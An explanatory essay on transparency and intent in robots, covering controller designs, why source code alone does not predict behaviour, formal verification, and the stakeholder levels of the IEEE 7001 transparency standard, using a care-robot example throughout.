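# Transparency of behaviour and intent in robots, and the IEEE 7001 standard

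## What it means for a robot to be transparent

A robot is transparent when the people it affects can get a true account, in a form they understand, of what it is doing, what it is about to do and why. Ethicists and governments have long called for this. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency appears in 73, more than any other principle, but they complain that each set defines it vaguely and in its own way. Their paper describes P7001, a draft standard that defines transparency precisely enough to test. The finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards.

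Suppose a care robot in an elderly woman's flat is carrying her tablets and a glass of water from the kitchen to the bedroom at nine in the evening, and it stops in the bedroom doorway.

The woman waiting in bed wants to know why the robot has stopped and whether it will start again by itself. She may also wonder what it would do if she were lying on the floor. Winfield and colleagues give questions like these as examples of what a user should be able to ask a care robot, because the answers let her predict what it will do. In its statement of the standard's purpose, IEEE also warns that people who find a care robot puzzling may lose confidence in it and use it less.

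A visitor who meets the robot in the doorway cares about which way it will move, so that he can get past, and not about the tablets. He may also want to know whether someone is steering it remotely and whether its camera is recording him.

Before the robot goes on sale, the safety certifier wants evidence that it stops whenever a person stands in its path. She needs a technical specification and records of how the maker tested the robot against it. If the robot learned its behaviour from data, she may also need to know where the data came from.

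If someone gets up in the dark and falls over a robot, an accident investigator needs to know what happened, when, and why the robot had stopped there. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. IEEE 7001 sets separate requirements for users, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

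Users want to know more than why a robot did something. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask the robot. Of these, 21.4% were about details of what the robot had done and 9.8% were why-questions. Participants rated questions about how the robot would handle trouble and make sure it was acting correctly as the most important, while why-questions had the second-lowest average importance of the twelve categories. That ranking may not hold when a robot does something that needs explaining. The videos were short clips from public demonstrations, and only a few of the written reports described a failure, so most participants saw little that needed an explanation.

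### The loop from sensors to motors

A robot works in a loop that roboticists describe as sensing, deciding and acting. Its sensors (cameras, laser scanners, touch switches, gauges in the joints) produce readings. Software called the controller turns those readings into commands, and the motors carry them out. The movement changes what the sensors pick up next, and the loop repeats, often many times a second. While the robot was stopped in the doorway, its controller kept issuing the command "speed zero". Why it did so depends on the kind of controller.

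A *reactive plan* is an ordered list of rules, each pairing a condition with an action. On every pass, the controller checks the conditions from the top and carries out the first rule whose condition is true. Suppose "if something is closer than half a metre, stop" is listed above "if carrying tablets, drive to the bedroom". A robot carrying tablets will stop when a visitor comes too close and drive on when the visitor has gone.

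A *behaviour tree* arranges similar checks and actions as branches. On each pass the program starts at the root and works downwards, and each node it reaches returns "success", "failure" or "still running". A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops at the first failure. A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. In the doorway, "drive through" has returned failure, and a fallback node has moved on to "wait".

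The psychological words in the name of a *belief-desire-intention agent* are labels for three kinds of data in its memory. Its beliefs describe the world (the door is open, a person is standing in it). Its desires are goals it could pursue, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to, along with the plans it has picked for them.

A *planner* has a model of what each available action requires and changes, and it searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. A robot with a planner may stop because the search has found no free route or is still running.

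All of this machinery is optional. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a policy, which is whatever selects the robot's actions, can run without a separate planner. In a *learned policy*, behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training, often billions of them, rather than from rules a programmer wrote, such as one about doorways. Most current demonstrations of household robots use a learned policy called a *vision-language-action model*. *MANGO* (2026) contrasts these models, which encode images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions into one shared representation, with older designs that split perception, planning and control into modules. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the model receives a new observation and the same one-sentence instruction at each step and outputs a list of numbers, such as joint velocities.

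How much of a robot's internal processing a person could read depends on the design of its model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) distinguishes three types. In some models, a single network turns images into movement. In others, a slow network interprets the scene and passes numbers with no plain meaning to a fast network that moves the robot. In hierarchical models, the upper part produces output a person can read, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn on the camera image, and a separately trained lower part carries it out.

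Kadam and Parsa also report that most of these models take only the current moment as input. A minute after the stop, such a model has no record of what caused it, so unless another program has kept one, the robot lacks the information to answer the woman's question truthfully.

Many robots combine these designs. A behaviour tree may select the errand, a planner may compute the route, and a learned policy may control the grip on the glass.

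### Transparency and explainability in the standard

In the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, transparency is "the transfer of information" to a stakeholder, meaning anyone with a legitimate interest in what the system does. The information can come from the system itself "or its designers". It must be honest, "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". The published standard keeps the definition's opening words, which *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes from page 14.

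Winfield and colleagues explain that *honest* excludes deceptive information as well as false information. Suppose the robot stopped because its battery was low. If its speech program announces "I am making room for you", that is false. "I always stop when someone is close" may be true and still deceive, because the listener will assume the robot stopped for that reason this time.

The information must also be *relevant to causes*. A robot that says "My wheels are in good order" may be honest, but the statement doesn't help explain what it did. A full log of sensor readings and commands probably contains the cause somewhere, and the working group argued about whether providing such a log is enough. The reader has to interpret a log, whereas an explanation is already an interpretation. Because the system generates the explanation, it can introduce errors or biases that the log doesn't have.

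*Level of abstraction* concerns how well the information suits the person receiving it. "Someone is in my way" is enough for the woman in bed. The engineer who repairs the robot may need the same cause described by the scanner's reading, 0.41 metres, and the half-metre threshold.

The words *or its designers* put part of the duty on people. Winfield and colleagues count anything from records of development decisions to interactive manuals as transparency measures. A vacuum cleaner with no voice can therefore be fairly transparent to its owner if it has a good manual, while a talking humanoid remains opaque to a certifier if its maker will not disclose how it was tested. In its description of the standard, IEEE warns that many well-designed systems are not transparent, because transparency has to be designed in. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) points out that publishing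 the source code does not make a system transparent either, because someone still has to interpret the logic behind a decision and explain it.

*Explainability* is narrower than transparency. The draft defines it as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders", which makes it the part of transparency that the woman and her visitor can use. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) compares its scoresheet with P7001, and a robot could do well on either and badly on the other. P7001 requires a "black box" recorder for accident investigators, but the scoresheet does not, because a system can give explanations without one. The scoresheet also covers whether a user can interact with an explanation, which is missing from P7001's sample assessment of a medical diagnosis system.

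### Intent, and what "the robot wants" can mean

The visitor in the doorway wants to know what the robot is trying to do, which the definition of transparency does not mention by name. Researchers call this "intent", but they use the word loosely. Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023), in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, reviewed 77 papers and found no clear definition. The term covered announcements of movement, bids for attention, reports of the robot's state, and requests for help, such as a blocked robot asking someone to clear its path. For checking whether a robot's statements are true, it is more useful to define intent narrowly, as the goal the controller is currently pursuing and the actions it has selected to reach it.

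Intent in this sense differs from behaviour and from mechanism. Behaviour is what a camera in the hall would show, such as the robot standing still in the doorway. Its intent may be to wait for the visitor and then go on to the bedroom. The mechanism is how the maker built it to do that, for instance with a rule about half a metre. A robot that has given up its errand because its battery is low looks the same on film but has a different intent. Two robots from different makers may both intend to wait for the visitor but have different mechanisms, one using a rule and the other the weights of a neural network.

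The statement "the robot wants to reach the bedroom" can be literally true of a robot controlled by a planner or a belief-desire-intention agent, because an entry in its memory names the bedroom as the goal. An engineer can read that entry, and if she deletes it, the robot stops pursuing that goal. A purely reactive plan has no such entry. The programmer had the bedroom in mind when she ordered the rules, so "wants" describes either her purpose or a pattern in the robot's movements. Vision-language-action models are an intermediate case. The model receives the instruction "take the tablets to the bedroom" at every step, but the instruction records what a person requested, and how strongly it governs the movement at any step depends on the weights.

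When no one can look up a robot's goal, it may still be possible to infer one from its behaviour. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) starts from an older account by Rao and Georgeff, in which an intention is a set of states that an agent has committed to reach. For an agent with perfect knowledge of its surroundings, the paper counts a policy as evidence of such an intention if no other available policy would be more likely to reach those states. But one action can be the best way to achieve several outcomes. Standing still may maximise both the chance that the visitor passes unhurt and the chance that the water stays in the glass.

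*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that can separate those two. In its first formulation, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. The robot therefore stopped for the visitor's safety if driving on would have been as good for it as waiting, had he been certain to pass unhurt either way. If waiting would still have been better, the robot had some other reason, perhaps the water. The visitor's annoyance at the delay is a side effect, because guaranteeing that he would be annoyed anyway gives the robot no reason to move. The test also counts steps towards a goal as intended. A coffee-fetching robot in the paper intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were sure to arrive without it.

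An agent may act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone, so the full definition of intention uses the smallest set of outcomes that together account for the choice. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. At the doorway, a robot that has mistaken a coat on a hook for a person may intend to let a person pass when nobody is there.

Ward and colleagues show that the purely behavioural version of the test agrees with the version based on the agent's internal model only if the agent is robustly optimal, which means roughly that it keeps choosing the best action when circumstances change. A robot with a fixed stopping rule does not adapt in this way. It would stop for the visitor even if his safety were guaranteed, so the behavioural test would detect no intention to protect him, even though the programmer wrote the rule to protect people.

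Most people who meet a robot in a hallway run no such tests. They say "it wants to let me through" and step forward, whether or not the robot stores a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described this habit in 1971, and *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* (2023) summarises his account. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, from how its designer meant it to work, or by treating it as if it were a rational agent and working out what it ought to do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett called the third approach the *intentional stance*. He applied all three to a chess computer, whose opponent does best to assume that it will look for a good move. On his view, as *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains, anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by assuming that it is rational counts as an intentional system, and we can leave open whether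 it *really* has beliefs.

There is some evidence that people talk about robots in this way. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes two studies. In the first, de Graaf and Malle found that people explain the behaviour of robots and humans in similar terms, and the paper concludes from this that people attribute intentionality to robots. In the second, Roselli and colleagues found that people in professions such as psychotherapy attribute intentions to robots more often than roboticists do. The first finding doesn't show that people believe robots have minds, because the "as if" in Dennett's account allows them to use the same words without that belief.

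*Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (2020) objects that the intentional stance is too crude a theory of how people read one another, let alone robots. We also predict people from their known biases, and when we catch someone deceiving us, we attribute beliefs to them that we could not infer by assuming they are rational. Defenders can reply that assuming rationality is safer with robots than with people because engineers build robots to be rational, but this holds only while the robot works as its designers planned. If a smear on the laser scanner stopped the robot, the visitor, reasoning that it wants to let him through, will step aside and expect it to drive on. The robot will stay where it is, and he needs to know about the smear to predict what it will do next.

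## Why reading the code does not tell you what a robot will do

If a smear on its laser scanner stops a robot in a doorway, a visitor could read the robot's whole program without finding out why it stopped. The program contains nothing about the smear, the room or the state of the motors. If the robot runs a learned policy, the program also leaves out the numbers that determine how it moves. Most people who meet a robot could not read its program anyway. Access to the code is still useful because, with some controllers, an expert can use it to prove things about the robot that years of watching it could not establish.

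### Two sensors, two motors and a lamp

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines, several of which engineers have since built. His Vehicles 2a and 2b each have two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it drives one of the motors. In Vehicle 2a, each sensor drives the motor on its own side. In Vehicle 2b, the wires cross, so each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side.

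Let *s* stand for a sensor's reading, *v* for a wheel's speed and *k* for a positive constant, with *l* and *r* marking left and right. The simplest version of the two wirings is then:

$$\text{uncrossed (2a):}\quad v_l = k s_l,\quad v_r = k s_r$$

$$\text{crossed (2b):}\quad v_l = k s_r,\quad v_r = k s_l$$

Pequeño-Zurro, Shaikh and Rañó (2019), in *Temporal changes in stimulus perception improve bio-inspired source seeking*, give the forward speed of such a vehicle as the average of its wheel speeds, and its turning rate ω as their difference divided by the distance *d* between the wheels:

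$$v = \frac{v_r + v_l}{2}, \qquad \omega = \frac{v_r - v_l}{d}$$

A positive ω means a left turn. Substituting the two wirings gives:

$$\omega_{2a} = \frac{k(s_r - s_l)}{d}, \qquad \omega_{2b} = \frac{k(s_l - s_r)}{d}$$

Both vehicles move forward at the same speed and differ only in the direction they turn. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 5 and the right sensor reads 3. If *k* is 0.1 metres per second per unit of light and the wheels are 0.2 metres apart, both vehicles move forward at 0.4 metres per second. Vehicle 2a turns right, away from the lamp, at one radian (about 57 degrees) per second. Vehicle 2b turns left, towards the lamp, at the same rate, and speeds up as it gets closer.

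Braitenberg expected people to describe the vehicles' behaviour in psychological terms. "Vehicle 2a is a COWARD, you would say," he wrote, as quoted in University of Sussex teaching notes, while 2b is "AGGRESSIVE, obviously". But neither vehicle stores a goal or anything else. These labels can also lead to wrong predictions. When the lamp is exactly in front, the two sensor readings are equal and neither vehicle turns, so the "coward" drives straight into the lamp.

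Each vehicle can be programmed in about two lines of code. Someone who has read them knows the whole rule, but can't predict whether the vehicle will turn left, turn right or stand still without knowing where the lamps are. They may not even be able to tell which vehicle the code belongs to. If it sets motor 1 from sensor 1 and motor 2 from sensor 2, the same code produces "fear" or "aggression" depending on which socket the technician plugged each cable into.

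A robot's surroundings also include other robots. In *Lab 4* (2007), a Swarthmore College student exercise, three simulated robots run the same variant of Vehicle 2b, and two of them carry light bulbs on their backs. Students ask three people to watch the robots and describe what they are doing. If an observer reports a leader and a follower, the difference comes from the bulbs and the starting positions, because the programs are identical.

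Knowing both the program and the room may still not be enough to predict what a robot will do. Pequeño-Zurro and colleagues cite a proof that a robot with Vehicle 2b's wiring, steering by the free space its laser scanner measures, can move chaotically. In chaotic motion, tiny differences at the start grow until the path is unpredictable. Some designers add unpredictability on purpose. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article by Kroll, Huey and colleagues about decisions made by computers, gives the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example. Fixed rules of motion might trap it in a corner of an oddly furnished room, so its program includes random movement to get it out.

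### Short programs and billions of weights

A program that runs a learned policy can be very short, because it only has to load the weights and apply them to each new set of readings. The same program may make a robot fold towels or pour water, depending on the weights. Kroll and colleagues point out that, in machine learning generally, a reviewer can tell from the source code which learning method the developers used, but not what decision rule came out of the data.

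The maker could also publish the weights, but reading a billion numbers at one per second would take about 32 years, and hardly any of them would mean anything alone. Winfield and colleagues single out neural networks and systems that keep learning as cases where transparency may be very difficult to design in. If a robot keeps learning after it goes on sale, the weights an inspector examined in spring may have changed by autumn.

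Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside a neural network cause its output. They have only recently turned to the networks that control robots. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found relatively little work on interpreting these networks.

Some of the first results are about information that a network contains but does not use properly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used probes, small models trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. They could decode the network's grounding, roughly the link between words and things in the scene, more than 99% of the time. The paper therefore places the fault in the later part of the model, which produces the movement. An inspector who found the right cup represented inside such a model could not conclude that the arm would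 reach for it.

Activation patching tests cause and effect more directly. Researchers run a model on two different instructions, copy some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and see whether the movement changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied this method to the movement-producing parts of two current models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. To its authors' knowledge, nobody had systematically examined how such models process changes in the wording of an instruction, or where in those parts they do it.

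The same paper cites a study by Grant and colleagues of five vision-language-action models. Averaging a model's internal numbers across its input sequence destroyed information the model needed to act, even though the averages scored well on a standard check of accuracy. This should make inspectors wary of summaries. Researchers with full access to a model can now find some of what it represents and test which parts affect its movements, but they are still far from rules that would let a certifier predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

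### Noise, timing and wear

Two robots with identical programs, and identical weights if they have any, can still behave differently because their bodies differ. The care robot, for example, has a rule that stops it when something is closer than half a metre. If its scanner is accurate to within two centimetres and a visitor stands 49 centimetres away, the scanner may read 48 on one pass and 51 on the next, and the robot will stop and start. Timing also affects behaviour, since a robot moving at half a metre per second travels another five centimetres if a busy processor delays the check by a tenth of a second.

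Wear can reverse what a machine does without any change to its code. Suppose Vehicle 2a is again directly in front of the lamp, but its left motor has aged and runs 10% slower than it should. With both sensors reading 4, the right wheel turns at 0.4 metres per second and the left at 0.36, so the vehicle drifts to the left. The lamp is now on its right, so the right sensor reads higher than the left, and the uncrossed wiring turns the vehicle further away. The worn vehicle may miss the lamp that a new one would have hit.

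A program can also command something the machine can't safely do. Kroll and colleagues note that hydraulic controls stiffen as the machine approaches a dangerous position, but a computer working the same controls may get no such warning and demand more than the motors or joints can tolerate. They say this is a particular problem for robotic arms.

In larger robots, one part of the software can pass an error to the next. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, describe a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner then pulled the car over instead of keeping it still. Pulling over is often sensible after a collision, so someone who read only the planner's code might have found nothing wrong with it. Yang and colleagues argue that transparency for such machines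 has to cover decisions that depend on real-time sensor readings. They also list disclosing the hardware's state as a requirement with no counterpart in purely digital AI.

The problem is smallest in the oldest kind of robot, the factory arm that repeats a fixed movement without sensory feedback. A Mint newspaper report from a Chicago trade show contrasts "deterministic" industrial robots, which follow fixed rules and produce a constant result, with "probabilistic" humanoids that run on AI. The contrast is useful but oversimplified, because a network with fixed weights can also give the same output every time if its input is exactly the same and its program adds no random numbers, although in a house the input is never exactly the same twice.

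### Most people cannot read it

Suppose the woman in bed asks why the robot has stopped, and the maker sends her 40,000 lines of source code. The code may be accurate, but she can't use it. The visitor in the doorway wouldn't have time to read it even if he were a programmer.

Experts miss things too. Kroll and colleagues recount that Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, sat for two years in code that anyone could read. Commercial tools designed to find that class of error missed it. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) ask how many people know the link between a car's brake pedal and its speed, and add that even specialists barely know everything that happens when they press a single button.

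People can ask an expert to read code for them, as they ask a surveyor to inspect a house. Source code is hard to read, so it is a poor substitute for an explanation, but that difficulty is a weak reason to withhold it from experts.

### Is disclosure necessary, and is it enough?

Kroll and colleagues go further and argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a computer system accountable. They were writing about tax audits, credit, and the US State Department's visa lottery, so parts of their argument may not apply to robots.

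The claim that disclosure is not *sufficient* applies to robots too, and with more force. Kroll and colleagues point out that reading code does not show how a program interacts with its environment, and that the same line can do very different things depending on the versions of the other software it relies on. People may also doubt whether the published rule is the one that decided their case, and a robot's owner can have the same doubt after every overnight update. Random choices make checking harder, because any outcome that a random process could have produced is consistent with its design. If a vacuum cleaner that moves at random knocks over a vase, its code can show only that it might have moved that way.

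The claim that disclosure is not *necessary* applies less well to robots. Kroll and colleagues propose that designers fix and record a rule before it is used, and make each decision reproducible from the rule and its inputs. The operator can then use cryptographic tools to prove to outsiders that it followed the rule, even if parts of the rule stay secret. The inputs to a visa lottery are the entries, all of which a computer can hold, but a robot's inputs are sensor readings, which can be wrong. If a robot's sensor reads 0.80 metres when a person is 0.41 metres away, proving that the robot applied its half-metre rule to that reading does not help the person. Such tools could show whether a robot obeyed its program without revealing the program, but finding out whether the robot is safe also requires tests on the physical machine.

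Some reasons for secrecy are weaker for robots than for other systems. Tax cheats can exploit a published audit rule, but it is hard to see who would gain from knowing when a care robot stops. Driverless cars may be an exception, since pedestrians who know that a car always yields may step out in front of it. Concerns about trade secrets and private recordings from people's homes apply to robots as much as to other systems.

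One of the article's own examples supports letting experts see the code of machines that can injure people. Regulators approved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, based on the manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug let it give unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths.

Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone will not prevent discrimination, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. This also applies to robots. If a maker chose the half-metre threshold after trials with people who walk unaided, the robot may apply it perfectly and still come too close to someone with a walking frame.

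### What a proof about the program can establish

The strongest case for reading the code comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. In one version, called model checking, an engineer writes the program and the property as logical formulas, and a tool searches every possible case for one in which the program breaks the property.

Suppose the care robot's controller tests three conditions: whether something is near, whether the robot is carrying tablets, and whether its battery is low. We want to prove that the controller commands zero speed whenever "near" is true. Three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations, and "near" is true in four of them. If the stopping rule is at the top of the list, it applies in all four, which completes the proof.

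If a programmer then adds a new rule above it, "if the battery is low, drive to the charger", the tool will report that the robot keeps driving when something is near and the battery is low. An observer could watch the robot for months without seeing anyone step into the doorway just as the battery runs down. With 20 conditions there are more than a million combinations, too many to observe but few enough for a computer to check. Rice's theorem, a mathematical result, shows that no method can do this for every program. Such checks work for programs that are simple enough to check exhaustively, or that their designers have structured to make proof possible.

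The proof covers only the step from the controller's data to its command. It does not show that the wheels stop when the controller commands zero speed, or that "near" is true whenever a person is near. A smear on the scanner can keep "near" false even when a person is near.

Some properties also depend on assumptions about the environment. The stopping property holds whatever happens around the robot, because the tool lets the three conditions take any values at any time. But to prove that "the robot eventually reaches the bedroom", the engineer has to assume that the visitor won't stand in the doorway for ever. If he does, the proof doesn't apply.

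Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues have applied model checking to controllers built as belief-desire-intention agents. Because these agents store their goals and beliefs as data, engineers can prove things about the robot's reasons as well as its movements. Fisher and colleagues use a speeding car to explain why that matters. The car may break the limit because it has a false belief about the limit, or because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. A verifier could prove that a car never chooses to exceed the limit it *believes* applies unless it believes a crash is otherwise unavoidable. If the car misreads a 30 sign as 80, it may drive at 80 without contradicting the proof.

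Someone must also decide what to prove. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check, and that most standards said little about autonomy or uncertainty. An engineer can write "speed zero when something is near" as a formula, but would struggle to write one for "never frightens the user".

A learned policy has no short list of conditions to search, but a maker can put a separate safety program between the policy and the motors. Mint reports that Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. If the part of such a system that decides when to stop is a short set of rules, engineers can verify those rules without understanding the weights that control everything else. The rules would still work only if the system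 recognised the hazard.

### What access to the code settles, and for whom

In a passage that Swarthmore College quotes, Braitenberg argues that watching a machine is not enough either, because many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour and nobody can determine exactly which one is inside without opening it. He adds that people who analyse a machine from outside tend to overestimate its complexity. An engineer who opens Vehicle 2b will find two wires and can rule out a stored goal, which she could not do by watching alone.

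A safety certifier can read the code of a symbolic controller to learn which rules the robot has and in what order it applies them. Kroll and colleagues add that reading code can show what data a program takes in, what kinds of output it can produce and which inputs it treats alike. The certifier can then test one input from each group and infer how the program handles the rest. This is one reason certifiers may need the source code, along with the materials to repeat the maker's own tests, at the higher levels of the draft standard. A certifier can learn much less from the code of a learned policy, so she has to rely more on tests and on records of the training data.

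An accident investigator can work out from the code what the robot would have done with given sensor readings, but needs recorded data to know what the readings were. An expert witness can tell a court whether the program contained a stopping rule. An expert could check for the visitor whether the robot's software can send camera images to the maker or accept commands from a remote operator, but not whether it was doing either while he stood in the doorway.

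## What the IEEE transparency standard requires

IEEE 7001 sets separate transparency requirements for five groups of people because they need different information. Source code can help a safety certifier, for example, but is no use to an ordinary user. A robot gets a separate score from 0 to 5 for each group, so it can score well for accident investigators and 0 for users.

### From a principle to a published standard

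The IEEE Standards Association began an international initiative in 2016 to examine ethical questions about autonomous and intelligent systems. More than 700 experts contributed to its reports, called *Ethically Aligned Design*, which set out eight general principles. Under the principle on transparency, the basis of any decision by such a system "should always be discoverable".

The initiative worked through committees on subjects such as law, autonomous weapons and affective computing (technology that detects or imitates emotion). In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* (2019), Winfield explains that each committee also had to propose new standards, and that fourteen working groups had started drafting by then. One of these projects was P7001, which IEEE traces directly to a recommendation in the general principles section of the reports. Fisher and colleagues date it to 2016, the same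 year as a sister project on data privacy. Projects on fail-safe design and on "nudging" by robots followed in 2017.

Winfield explained the aims of P7001 in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017). He argued from what he called a "radical proposition", that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He identified five stakeholder groups and left room for more. The 2021 draft still had five, but one of them, "wider society", had been expanded to include bystanders, such as visitors. In 2017, Winfield thought documentaries and similar science communication could serve that group.

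Early on, Winfield also expected the standard to recommend ways of fixing a system's shortcomings, but the published version gives designers no advice on how to make a system transparent.

Winfield and twelve co-authors described the draft standard in a July 2021 paper. They knew of no earlier attempt to write a standard on transparency. According to the university repository entry for Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022), *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, IEEE approved the final text on 8 December 2021 and published it on 4 March 2022. The "2021" in the standard's full name, IEEE 7001-2021, is the year of approval. However, IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), an entry in an engineering catalogue, gives the December date as the publication date.

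Three IEEE societies sponsored the standard, those for vehicle technology, intelligent transport, and robotics and automation. The American National Standards Institute's web store lists it as active and as the most recent version (IEEE, 2021). Anyone can download the text for free through the IEEE GET programme (IEEE, 2022).

### Which systems the standard covers

The standard applies to all autonomous systems, physical or not. IEEE gives care robots and vehicles with automated driving as physical examples, and medical diagnosis programs and chatbots as non-physical ones. The draft defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to data or a stimulus, with varying degrees of human intervention. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, as does a care robot that sometimes hands control to a remote operator, but a factory arm that repeats one movement without sensing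 anything arguably does not.

The published scope singles out systems that could cause physical, psychological, societal, economic, environmental or reputational harm. The harm may be indirect, as when a system lets unauthorised people access confidential data. A care robot that films its owner could therefore be a concern even if it never touches anyone.

IEEE 7001 covers systems that use machine learning. It also covers the data sets used to train them when an assessor considers the transparency of the whole system. The working group knew that neural networks would be hard to explain, but the standard does not exempt them.

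The standard excludes the transparency of one system to another. If two care robots agree by radio which of them will go through a door first, the standard has no requirements for what they transmit to each other. It does cover how the parts inside one robot interact, which matters for accidents like the one with the San Francisco taxi. It also covers the engineering process, so a maker's records of how it designed and tested a robot are in scope.

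Winfield and colleagues call P7001 a process standard, meaning it specifies what kind of transparency a measure must provide and how to check whether the measure is present, but not how to build it. A robot may answer "why" questions by looking up a rule, reading its planner's search or using some other method. The draft is very general even about the recorder for accident investigators.

The standard is deliberately general. IEEE calls it an "umbrella" from which others could develop standards for particular fields, such as driverless cars or medical technology. Winfield and colleagues imagined a series numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, each using the general definitions and making them more precise. They would see these new standards, and the use of IEEE 7001 on real systems, as signs of its success.

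### How the working group made transparency testable

Unlike standards that only offer guidelines, IEEE 7001 sets requirements, so an assessor must be able to tell whether a system meets them. Writing such requirements was a major challenge, because transparency is not a single physical quantity like energy consumption, which a meter can measure.

The working group began with the observation that people's ability to find things out comes in degrees. An accident investigator may have no way to discover the cause, or she may have a detailed timeline. How well a user understands a robot depends a great deal on how the maker presents its documentation. The group picked points along these ranges and described each as a property that is either demonstrably present or not. Level 0 means no transparency, and level 5 is the most that a system can achieve. The group chose five levels above zero as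 a compromise between making the scale reasonably fine and making each level easy to tell from the next.

To check level 3 for users, for example, an assessor activates the robot's "why did you just do that?" function and sees whether it explains the robot's previous action. Two assessors are much more likely to agree about this than about how transparent the robot is overall.

A yes-or-no test shows little about quality, so a clear manual and a muddled one might both pass. The definition helps somewhat by requiring information to be honest and in a meaningful form. A button that played "I am making room for you" after every stop would look like a level 3 feature, but it would fail the definition whenever the robot had stopped for another reason. An assessor can find the button in seconds, but checking whether its answers are true takes much more work.

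Winfield and colleagues describe other difficulties in drafting the standard. The definitions had to be general enough to apply to both a care robot and a loan recommendation program, yet precise enough for someone to judge whether a system met them. The working group could not always foresee why a group of people would want information, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure it. It also had to consider media other than writing and speech, which people tend to assume explanations should use. A diagram may work better, and an alarm is more useful when everyone nearby needs to know something immediately.

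The table below shows the levels for robots as the 2021 paper presents them. The paper gives abbreviated definitions for users and accident investigators. For the other three groups, it describes some levels in its main text and others through two invented products, a robot teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. A dash marks a level that the paper does not describe by number.

| Level | Users | Public and bystanders | Safety certifiers | Accident investigators | Lawyers and expert witnesses |
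|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | People are unlikely to mistake the robot for anything but a machine, and it identifies itself | Documents that show how the maker verified and validated the robot, with a technical specification | A device that captures and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident | Certified quality management |
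| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | Cues that show where the sensors are, and public information about what data the robot stores and why | Descriptions of the system and of how the maker validated it | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and outputs to the motors | An ethical risk assessment |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | – | A high-level model or simulation of the robot | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | Processes of ethical governance |
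| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | – | – | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions | Complete audit trails for levels 1 to 3 |
| 5 | Not defined | – | – | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | – |

These levels come from the draft, and the published standard may differ in detail. A draft from June 2020 ran to 76 pages, and the published text has just over 50. The 2021 paper leaves level 5 for users undefined, but the published standard may define it, since the IEEE Standards Association describes that version as having five levels for every group. A maker that wants to claim a level should work from the published wording.

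### What each group needs

The woman in bed needs to understand what the robot is doing and why without having to study it. In 2017, Winfield wrote that transparency builds users' trust. The 2021 paper says that it "builds and calibrates confidence", which is an improvement because users can trust a robot too much. The woman may assume that the robot will call for help if she falls, even though it wasn't built to do so. An accurate account of the robot should then make her trust it less.

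At level 1, the user's manual might say that the robot stops when anyone comes within half a metre and moves on when the way is clear. At level 2, the user could drag a figure into a doorway on a screen and watch a simulated robot stop. At level 3, the user could ask the real robot why it had just stopped and get an answer in speech or text. Under the paper's wording, the robot has to explain only its previous action, so it could meet level 3 without being able to explain earlier ones.

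Level 4 lets a user ask what the robot would do in a hypothetical situation, such as if she fell down or forgot to take her medicine. Users may value such questions more than "why" questions, judging by ratings that Wachowiak and colleagues collected.

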